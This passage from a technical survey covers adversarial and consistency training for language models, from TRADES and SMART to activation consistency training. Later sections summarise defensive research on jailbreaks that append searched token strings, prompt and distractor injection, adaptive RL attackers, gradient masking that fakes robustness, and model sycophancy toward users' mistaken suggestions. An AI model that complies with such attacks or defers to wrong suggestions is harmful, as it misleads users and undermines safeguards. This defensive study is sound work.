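$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,\qquad F=\sum_a p(a\,|\,x)\,g_a g_a^{\top},\quad g_a=\nabla_x\log p(a\,|\,x).$$

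The matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output is to the input. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity along one of them. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along the most sensitive direction produces a divergence of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction produces an expected divergence of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times the average eigenvalue.

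Suppose there are 100 dimensions, one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 99 are 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$,

$$\text{random: }\tfrac12(0.05)^2\cdot\frac{100+99}{100}\approx 0.0025,\qquad \text{worst: }\tfrac12(0.05)^2\cdot 100 = 0.125.$$

The worst direction changes the output fifty times as much as an average random one. Trying many random directions hardly helps to find it, because fewer than one in a trillion would produce even half the worst divergence.

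Finding the worst direction takes little computation. Since the gradient is zero at the original input, Miyato and colleagues first move a tiny distance in a random direction $d$. The gradient there is proportional to $Fd$, so computing it multiplies each component of $d$ by the matching eigenvalue. Repeating this step, called power iteration, soon makes the component with the largest eigenvalue dominate. In the example, a typical random direction has a component of 0.1 along the sensitive direction and about 0.995 across all the others together. One iteration turns these into 10 and 0.995. After rescaling to length 0.05, the perturbation produces a divergence of 0.124, close to the maximum of 0.125. Miyato and colleagues also found that one iteration was enough on their benchmarks.

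The noise penalty pushes down every eigenvalue equally, while the adversarial penalty pushes down only the largest. Multiplying the noise penalty by 100 would match the adversarial penalty's effect on the sensitive direction, but it would have the same effect on the other 99 directions. Some of those may carry information that the model needs, such as the difference between 8 and 9.

Miyato and colleagues tested both penalties on unperturbed images:

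| Training data | Error with random noise | Error with adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 60,000 labels | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels | 6.30% | 5.81% |

The search helped most when labels were scarce. These figures measure accuracy on unaltered inputs, so they support the claim that the search helps a model learn from few labels but give little evidence of whether it helps the model resist attacks.

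### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested that resistance directly. Their method, TRADES, starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong when they are unperturbed. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some perturbation within the budget can push across a decision boundary. On the pencil problem, Model C's mistake counts toward natural error. Model B's counts toward boundary error because it answered 38 until the irrelevant sentence was added.

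TRADES gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is now the model's whole output distribution. The first term trains for the correct label on the original input. The second is a consistency loss that pushes the decision boundary away from the data, and $\beta$ sets its weight. TRADES searches with PGD and, like virtual adversarial training, starts a tiny random distance from the original input to escape the zero gradient. Unlike virtual adversarial training, it lets both outputs move during the weight update.

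Zhang and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss on random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Mądry and colleagues' objective | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The first row supports the eigenvalue argument: a network that had learned to ignore random noise almost always failed against perturbations found by search. The last two rows show how $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robustness.

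### Carrying the method over to language models

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar penalty when fine-tuning BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to classify text. The search perturbs the input embeddings, and the penalty discourages sudden changes of output between neighbouring inputs. It uses a symmetrized divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, so the order of the two outputs does not matter. A second penalty discourages sudden changes to the model during fine-tuning by comparing its outputs on the unperturbed training data before and after each update.

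On RTE, a small dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one passage implies another, SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Most of this gain didn't require the smoothness penalty, since accuracy reached 70.8% with only the penalty on sudden updates. With only the smoothness penalty, it reached 71.2%, so either penalty alone was enough to stabilize fine-tuning on about 2,500 examples. Smoothness mattered more on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples. BERT scored 84.5% without either penalty, 84.8% with only the penalty on updates, 85.4% with only the smoothness penalty and 85.6% with both.

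All of these tests used ordinary text except ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead language models. On ANLI, SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% when the models with and without SMART were trained on the same combined data. ANLI does not pair each question with a perturbed version, so the score does not measure whether answers became more consistent.

### When a perturbed embedding matches no text

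Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Embedding space is continuous, but only a finite set of its points corresponds to tokens, so the search usually ends at an input that no user could enter. Li and Qiu (2021) accept this in *TAVAT* because finding a harmful replacement among real words takes a lot of computation. It requires trying many combinations, while a gradient step changes the embeddings of every token at once.

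The perturbation budget is hard to choose because one large enough to turn a word into its synonym may also turn it into a word with a different meaning. SMART let each coordinate of an embedding move by only 0.00001, far too little to turn one word into another. TAVAT adjusts the budget for each token, giving a larger one to tokens whose perturbations have grown larger. This makes the search more effective, and it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes RTE and MNLI, from 78.3 to 80.9. In arithmetic, however, the most sensitive tokens may well be the quantities, so a rule like this could give the largest budget to the 8 in "8 pencils", even though changing the 8 should change the answer.

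Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Data Augmentation*, tested whether smoothness in embedding space protects against changes to real words. They attacked BERT classifiers by replacing words until the predicted label changed or the attack gave up. FreeLB in the table below is another method that trains on adversarial embeddings. The datasets contain film reviews (IMDB and MR), restaurant reviews (Yelp) and news stories (AG News), and the figures show accuracy under attack:

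| Fine-tuning method | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0% | 48.7% | 32.7% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 13.7% | 40.0% | 30.1% | 24.0% |
| SMART | 11.0% | 43.7% | 40.3% | 22.6% |
| Mixtures of real words | 30.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 33.9% |

Embedding-space training helped on some datasets and did considerable harm on IMDB, although clean accuracy there stayed near 94% for all four methods.

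The last row shows Zhou and colleagues' own method. A second language model estimates which words could stand in each position, and the method replaces each embedding with a weighted average of those words' embeddings. It adds random noise to the weights and penalizes any change in the classifier's output. It did better than both adversarial methods on all four datasets without an adversarial search. A search beats random noise when both explore the same set of perturbations, but here random mixtures of plausible words prepared the classifier for word replacements better than the worst shifts in arbitrary directions.

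### Why embedding-space training can still help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against perturbed inputs. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In their setting, the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow an unknown linear rule, and the model must predict $y$ for a new $x$. The model first multiplies each $x_i$ by an embedding matrix $W$. During training, an opponent shifts the embedded examples by up to $\varepsilon$ each. At test time, the opponent instead shifts the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, before the model embeds them. The expected squared error $R$ under the worst such shift satisfies

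$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits constant factors. Since $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, a larger budget $\varepsilon$ in embedding space lowers the bound on the error from shifts in input space.

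When the embedding is linear, shifting the input by $\rho$ shifts the embedding by at most $\rho$ times the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. A model that withstands every embedding shift up to that size therefore also withstands the input shift. The same argument covers swapping one token for another if the perturbation budget is at least the distance between their embeddings.

The theorem applies to a single-layer linear transformer that solves linear regression, and to a simplified training loss that is an upper bound on the real one. It gives only an upper bound on the error, so a falling bound does not prove that the error falls. The $O(1)$ term remains however large $\varepsilon$ becomes. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, predictions shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows for a fixed $W$, and a model that always predicts zero is perfectly smooth but has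 learned nothing from the examples.

Experiments on six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters show that the effect extends beyond the linear case. Fu and Wang trained the models on perturbed embeddings to refuse harmful requests, then attacked them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to overcome refusals. Training reduced the success rate of one attack, which appends a string of tokens chosen by a search, from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B. The attack's success rate fell on all six models. But a refusal can stay the same across very different harmful prompts, while the answer to an arithmetic problem has to change when a single digit does. The experiments do not test whether a model can become stable against changed wording and still respond to small changes that affect the answer.

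### Editing the words as well

Adversarial training can also perturb the text itself. In *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, Bai, Li and colleagues replace, insert, delete or shuffle words in the instruction that precedes a task. In one example, "give the correct answer" becomes "give the forty answer". The question doesn't change, so neither does the correct answer. In the pencil problem, this would garble a line such as "Solve the following exercise" but leave the text about Maya's pencils unchanged.

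The word edits are random, and the adversarial part still happens in embedding space. The method measures how far the edits distorted the instructions, either by counting changed words or by comparing embeddings of the original and edited instructions. It then adds a random shift to the embeddings, smaller when the distortion is greater, and takes one gradient step to increase the loss. The training loss combines the loss on the edited text with the loss on its perturbed embeddings.

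Bai and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as finding names in a text. The best of six kinds of edit raised F1, a score that penalizes both missed and spurious items, by 0.2 to 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing the best of six inflates these gains somewhat, though most of the edits also helped individually. These scores don't measure how often an edited instruction changes an answer, so the gain in consistency is unknown. Training on reworded prompts avoids the mismatch between embeddings and text, but it needs a reliable source of rewordings that keep the meaning.

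### False smoothness

With all the adversarial methods above, training can lower the loss by making the inner search fail. Suppose a model gives 38 a probability of 0.98 for every embedding shift up to 0.04 in some direction, and a probability of 0.10 beyond that. The model is unstable within a budget of 0.05, but its output is flat around the original input, so the gradient there is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The search returns a harmless perturbation and the training loss is close to zero, a failure called gradient masking. The approximation $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ fails in the same way, because $F$ describes the output only very close to the input. A very jagged surface can also mask the gradient, because each step then follows a different direction.

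Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this happens by chance in a widely used method. They trained the same network with TRADES several times on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and changed only the random seed. They then compared PGD with Square Attack, which tries out changes without using gradients, and with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines Square Attack with three other attacks. Two of the runs came out as follows:

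| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy under PGD than the regular run, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack has less information than PGD, so if it does more damage, the gradients are misleading. Developers commonly keep the version of a model with the highest PGD score, which tends to select for misleading gradients.

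With a batch size of 256, masking occurred in all ten runs at $\beta=1$, in seven of ten at $\beta=3$ and in none at $\beta=6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more common. On CIFAR-10, masking occurred in one of six runs at $\beta=1$ and in none at the higher values. These results give no particular reason to doubt the 56.61% that Zhang and colleagues reported at $\beta=6$, although they used a different network.

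During the unstable runs, accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the originals, which means the search was finding helpful perturbations instead of the most harmful ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the consistency loss is responsible because it compares two outputs of the same model. The search looks for perturbations that increase the difference between the outputs, and training reduces that difference, so the model can adapt to the particular perturbations that the search produces. In the epoch they examined, the gradient of the consistency loss jumped repeatedly as the masking set in, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady.

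Some runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update, and Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. After each pass through the training data, they estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget from the point where the search stopped. If the estimate is too high, the search has failed, and they add random noise to the images in the next ten batches to move the model out of the masked region. For the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching the regular runs.

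The same doubt applies to language models. SMART's 11% under word replacement on IMDB could come from masked gradients or from the mismatch between embedding shifts and real words, and Zhou and colleagues' test cannot separate the two. A low loss on perturbed embeddings is therefore weak evidence of stability until a search that works without gradients, such as the word-by-word search in *MSCR*, confirms it.

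## How is a model trained to answer reworded prompts alike?

A shift in embedding space may match no text at all, so many methods for language models start from changes that a person could actually type. They pair a clean prompt $x$ with a changed version $x'$ and penalize the model for treating the two differently:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D\big(r(x),\, r(x')\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The developer chooses the distance $D$ and the quantity that should agree, $r$, which is usually the output distribution or the activations (the intermediate vectors that the model's layers compute).

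Most of these methods take $x'$ from a fixed collection of paraphrases, typos or inserted sentences. Training becomes adversarial only when it selects the changes that disturb the current model most. For example, it could compute the loss on ten paraphrases of a problem and train on the one with the highest loss. It could also run a full inner search for a disruptive change. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which searches for an embedding shift that acts like a paraphrase and then trains the model on it.

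### One update, worked through

Suppose the model gives three answers to the pencil problem: 38, which is correct, 33, which also subtracts the short pencils, and 43, which subtracts only the short pencils. Their probabilities are $P = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ for the original prompt and $Q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ with the irrelevant sentence. The average is $M = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\Big(0.8\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.6}+0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(0.4\log_2\tfrac{0.4}{0.6}+0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\Big)=0.154.$$

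The answer 43 contributes nothing because its probability is the same in both cases.

A model computes these probabilities from a score for each answer. One step of gradient descent on the divergence, with a learning rate of 1, changes the score of answer $a$ under the perturbed prompt by

$$-\tfrac12\,Q_a\Big(\ln\tfrac{Q_a}{M_a}-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)\Big),$$

with natural logarithms throughout. This adds 0.10 to the score of 38 and subtracts 0.10 from the score of 33. The matching formula for the original prompt subtracts 0.07 from 38 and adds 0.06 to 33. Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss on a known answer, gives a much larger push. It adds $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ to the score of 38 under the perturbed prompt and subtracts 0.5 from the score of 33.

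| Loss used for the step | Original prompt (38 / 33 / 43) | Perturbed prompt (38 / 33 / 43) | Divergence (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.154 |
| Divergence only | 0.78 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.114 |
| Cross-entropy on both prompts | 0.84 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.27 / 0.08 | 0.050 |
| Both losses | 0.83 / 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.030 |

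Training on the divergence alone pulls the two distributions towards each other, so the correct answer, 38, becomes less likely under the original prompt. Training on cross-entropy brings them closer together than the divergence does, even though the loss does not include a comparison between them, because it pushes both towards 38. The example treats the scores under the two prompts as separate, but in a real model they depend on the same weights, so each update affects both.

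### Matching outputs when the answer is known

Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL) uses all three terms. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, minimize

$$L=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}(x',y)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy on the correct output $y$ and JS is the divergence between the two predictions, averaged over the output tokens. Paraphrases can lead to outputs of different lengths, so for them the method first averages each output's distributions over all its tokens and then compares the two averages. This version ignores the order of the tokens.

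The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to interpret commands to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model must name the intent, setting an alarm, and label the details, such as the time. They perturbed the commands with synonyms, paraphrases and similar-sounding words, as when "give me more lite" becomes "give mi moore lite". The table shows how much of the resulting loss in performance each kind of training recovered, averaged over the three perturbation families:

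| Added to training on clean commands | Intents | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | 9% | 15% |
| Cross-entropy on perturbed commands | 46% | 49% |
| Both (PPCL) | 59% | 69% |
| Cross-entropy on about ten times as many perturbed commands | 58% | 59% |

As in the worked example, most of the effect comes from the cross-entropy. Adding the divergence still helps about as much as a tenfold increase in perturbed data, which is useful when good rewordings are scarce.

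Some rewordings changed the meaning of the prompt. The paraphrasing model turned "create an alarm for today at ten am" into "set a reminder for today at ten am", and the researchers count a calendar reminder as an error, though a user who asked for a reminder might well want one. The pair had passed an automatic similarity check, but training on such pairs teaches a model to ignore a real difference.

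Averaging over tokens can also hide the change that matters. If the model's predictions differ by 0.154 at one token of a 20-token solution and agree everywhere else, the average divergence is only 0.008, yet that token may decide which number the model subtracts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, start from the premise that instability is concentrated in a few parts of an output, such as a name, a quantity or a conclusion. They split the output into $U$ segments, measure how far the internal representation of each one drifts, and minimize

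$$\frac1U\sum_u d_u+\frac1\beta\log\sum_u e^{\beta d_u}.$$

The first term is the average drift. The second approximates the largest drift, so training concentrates on the worst segment. The experiments compare complete training methods on summarization and do not measure how concentrated the instability is. The segment method had mixed results against SMART with the language model BART. On one set of news articles, it preserved more of the overlap with reference summaries, but the meaning of its summaries shifted slightly more. On another set, both results were reversed.

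### Reordering the premises of a problem

A method can omit the divergence if cross-entropy on changed prompts provides most of the benefit. In *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) omit it in symmetry-enhanced training, their method for multi-step reasoning. They treat a problem as a graph in which some quantities are known and the others follow from them. Shuffling the sentences that state these relations, or adding quantities unrelated to the one being asked for, doesn't change the answer. The researchers fine-tune the model to write the same worked solution for every version.

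They trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems that needed two or three steps and tested it on problems with one to four. The premises came in the order of the solution, in random order or in reverse:

| Method | Solution order | Random order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| More worked solutions, same problem text | 79.6% | 44.1% | 32.9% |
| Eight paraphrases and a majority vote, no further training | 64.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
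| Symmetry-enhanced training | 80.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% |

Varying the problem text almost eliminated the effect of premise order, but varying the solutions did not. Ordinary fine-tuning had used only problems whose premises appeared in the order the solution needed them, so the model could learn to work through them from top to bottom.

On a second benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning gave 71% to 73% accuracy in every order, and symmetry-enhanced training added 11 to 12 points. Training on extra versions of a problem can therefore raise accuracy even when order causes little inconsistency.

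The problems come from templates that name every quantity explicitly, so shuffling the sentences doesn't change the answer. In ordinary prose, a sentence such as "she then buys twice as many" depends on what comes before it, and moving it could change the answer. The researchers leave paraphrasing to future work.

### When nobody has labelled the answers

Without known answers, a method must decide what the outputs should agree on. An earlier method, swarm distillation, pulls the predictions for all wordings towards their average, much like the divergence-only row in the worked example. Flip-Flop Consistency takes a vote instead. If more than half of the wordings lead to the same answer $c$, that answer becomes the training label for all of them. If there is no majority, training skips the problem. The loss for $V$ wordings is

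$$L=-\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p(c\,|\,x_v)+\beta\,\mathrm{JS}(T)+\frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{KL}(q_s\,\|\,\bar q_T).$$

$T$ contains the wordings for which the model predicts the majority answer most confidently, and $S$ contains the rest. The second term brings the predictions $q$ within $T$ closer together, and the third pulls the predictions in $S$ towards the average prediction of $T$. When the model confidently predicts the same answer for every wording, $S$ is empty and the third term disappears.

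Suppose a model answers five wordings of the pencil problem with 38, 38, 38, 33 and 43. The label is 38, and the confident wordings come from the first three. Averaging all five predictions would have left some probability on 33 and 43.

Hejabi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 wordings per problem. They measured agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen wordings lead to the same answer, and F1 against the true labels:

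| Method | Change in agreement | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Majority label only | +11.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Flip-Flop Consistency (all terms) | +11.6 points | +8.9 points |

Almost all of the gain comes from cross-entropy on the majority label. The alignment terms add half a point of F1 and do not improve agreement, a smaller contribution than the divergence term made in PPCL. Training on the majority label helps only where the majority tends to be right. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose by two points while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0, so the training reinforced some of the model's existing errors.

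### Learning from the model's own clean response

Sometimes the developer knows which version of a prompt is more trustworthy. A question without a user's mistaken guess is a better basis for an answer than the same question with it. Bias-augmented consistency training uses the response to the clean prompt as the target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, apply it in three steps:

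1. The model answers the clean question, in half of the examples with a chain of thought.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B.
3. They fine-tune the model to produce its original response to the question with the cue.

The cue points to a randomly chosen option, which is sometimes the correct one. If it always pointed to a wrong option, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

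Before training, GPT-3.5 chose the suggested wrong answer 23 percentage points more often with the cue than without it. Training reduced this gap to 3 points on new tasks, an 86% reduction, and also helped, to a lesser extent, with cues that were absent from training. A control model trained on its own responses to questions without the cue still had a gap of 16 points. Fine-tuning on self-generated text therefore explains some of the improvement, but most of it depends on pairing those responses with prompts that contain the cue.

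In the worked example, this method would sample targets from $P$ and leave the original prompt alone. Under the perturbed prompt, a step on average adds 0.4 to the score for 38 and subtracts 0.4 from the score for 33, which raises the probability of 38 from 0.40 to 0.58.

The same arithmetic explains why the targets should be fresh, meaning that the current model generates them just before training. If the targets follow a distribution $t$, the average change in the scores is proportional to

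$$t-Q=(P-Q)+(t-P).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cue, which training should remove. The second is the difference between the source of the targets and the model. It is zero when the responses are fresh, because then $t = P$. If the responses come from an older model, training also teaches that model's mistakes and style.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways training targets become stale. The targets may come from a less capable model, or they may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. Fresh responses avoid the second problem if the model already follows the new guidelines on clean prompts.

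The evidence on the first problem is mixed. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma and Gemini models to resist users' mistaken suggestions, training on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 gave worse results than training on fresh ones for every model, apart from one tie in resistance to the suggestions. For jailbreaks, the older responses came from the immediately preceding generation of models and sometimes worked better than fresh ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered more harmless requests after training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on fresh ones. Responses that are one generation old may be too similar to the current model's to do much harm.

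This jailbreak training is also closer to adversarial training than the basic recipe is. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one. The disguises they kept had therefore all worked on the starting model, but they did not repeat the selection as the model improved.

### Matching internal states

Two prompts can also be made to agree before the model writes anything. Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) compares the final-layer vector at the last token. Pulling the vectors of paraphrases together is not enough, because a model could satisfy that aim by giving every prompt the same vector. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, therefore also push different problems apart:

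$$L_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

The vector $h$ represents the original prompt with its answer, $h^+$ the same problem and answer with a paraphrased instruction, and each $h_j^-$ a different problem and answer under the same instruction. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With $\tau = 0.05$, raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its exponential by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the loss is sensitive to small differences. Training adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy, but weighting the added loss too heavily damages the model's ability to generate text.

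The negative examples train the model to keep different problems distinct, which addresses the difficulty with 8 and 9 pencils. However, CoIN takes these examples from other entries in the same dataset, which usually differ from the original problem by much more than one digit.

Yan and colleagues used CoIN to train Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on paraphrased instructions, then tested it on ten language tasks with new instructions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, CoIN raised accuracy by 1.9 points on unperturbed instructions, 1.5 on paraphrases, 3.8 on typos and 4.4 on word replacements. Since accuracy also rose on unperturbed instructions, only part of the gain reflects greater robustness. The PPCL and CoIN experiments used different models, tasks and scores, so their results do not show which method is better.

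Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares activations at every layer. For layers $l$ and token positions $t$, it minimizes the average of

$$\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x')-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before training, so the clean activations stay fixed as a target. The comparison covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. In the pencil problem, this runs from "Maya gives 10 pencils to a friend" to the final question. The words are identical in both versions, but their activations differ because the longer prompt has already mentioned the short pencils.

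When Irpan and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations with those from the clean prompt, a technique called patching, the model resisted mistaken suggestions 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training based on this idea is meant to make the model produce similar activations without patching.

The activation and output methods prevented deference to users' mistakes about equally well. The output method was much better against jailbreaks, cutting their average success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 5.7%, compared with 38.1% for the activation method. However, the output-trained model also refused more harmless requests. The two methods change the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, so a model can give the same answer while processing the prompts differently.

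### What happened when the tester adapted

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared the two methods on five reasoning models. It tested them against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is supposed to process. Both methods worked well on most of the models against a fixed set of attacks.

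The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. Adversarial training includes the same kind of search for attacks, but here it was run after the defence was complete. The output method lost much of its protection, while the activation method held up better on nearly all the models. Against prompt injection, however, one model was safer with the output method, and neither method protected another model much. In one case, the output method did better than the activation method on the fixed test but worse on the adaptive one.

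One plausible reason is that the output method trains a model to reproduce a long chain of thought, while the activation method acts on a few tokens just before the reasoning begins. A model that does well on a fixed set of changes may still fail when someone searches for new ones. The experiments concern refusals and ignored instructions, so they do not show which method would better protect an arithmetic answer.

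### Cleaning the prompt first

A rival approach leaves the solver as it is and repairs the prompt. In self-denoising, a model receives a damaged instruction with some examples of corrected ones and rewrites it before the task begins. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared this with representation alignment, which trains the middle-layer activations for a damaged instruction to match those for the original. They used Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 on three classification tasks, and searched for the edits that reduced accuracy most. The table shows the share of accuracy lost:

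| Method | Word replacements | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Representation alignment | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Self-denoising | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Self-denoising with a fine-tuned model, repeated | 7.2% | 3.0% |

By the paper's overall measure, self-denoising reduced the loss by 41.7% without training and by 59.2% with fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% for alignment. Most of the untrained version's advantage comes from typos, which are easy to recognize and reverse. Alignment did better on word replacements, which may leave an instruction that still reads like a normal sentence.

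Self-denoising requires at least one extra model call for each new instruction. Here it repaired only the instruction, which is the same for every problem in a task. Cleaning the problems themselves would be riskier. The cleaning model might change a quantity, and it could remove the sentence about the short pencils only by identifying it as irrelevant, which the solver failed to do.

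## How is a reasoning model trained against an opponent that tries to mislead it?

Most of the methods above rely on fixed collections of changed prompts, which can be replaced with an opponent that learns alongside the solver. During training, the opponent writes text and earns a reward when it misleads the solver, while the solver earns a reward for reaching the right answer despite the text. This is called self-play when one model plays both roles.

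Most of these methods use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem $G$ times, each attempt earns a reward $R_i$ of one or zero, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. If the model solves the pencil problem in 7 of 8 attempts, $\bar R$ is 0.875 and $\sigma_R$ is 0.33, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

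When all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that always solves the original pencil problem therefore gets no further training from it, even if adding the sentence about short pencils would mislead it.

### What clean problems leave untrained

Reinforcement learning on clean problems may even make a model easier to distract. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, compared two versions of the open model OLMo 2 7B, from just before and just after its reinforcement learning stage. They inserted an unrelated task into each prompt, along with an instruction that conflicted with the original task. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

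| Inserted task | MATH, before | MATH, after | MMLU-Redux, before | MMLU-Redux, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 32.5% | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| Arithmetic | 12.4% | 9.8% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Coding | 31.4% | 29.0% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Matching brackets | 19.5% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 17.4% | 14.0% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Logic puzzle | 13.8% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 0.9% |

The paper's table reverses the "before" and "after" headings, apparently by mistake, since this contradicts the paper's text. The developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), supports the order used here, with MATH scores of 30.3 before the stage and 32.5 after it.

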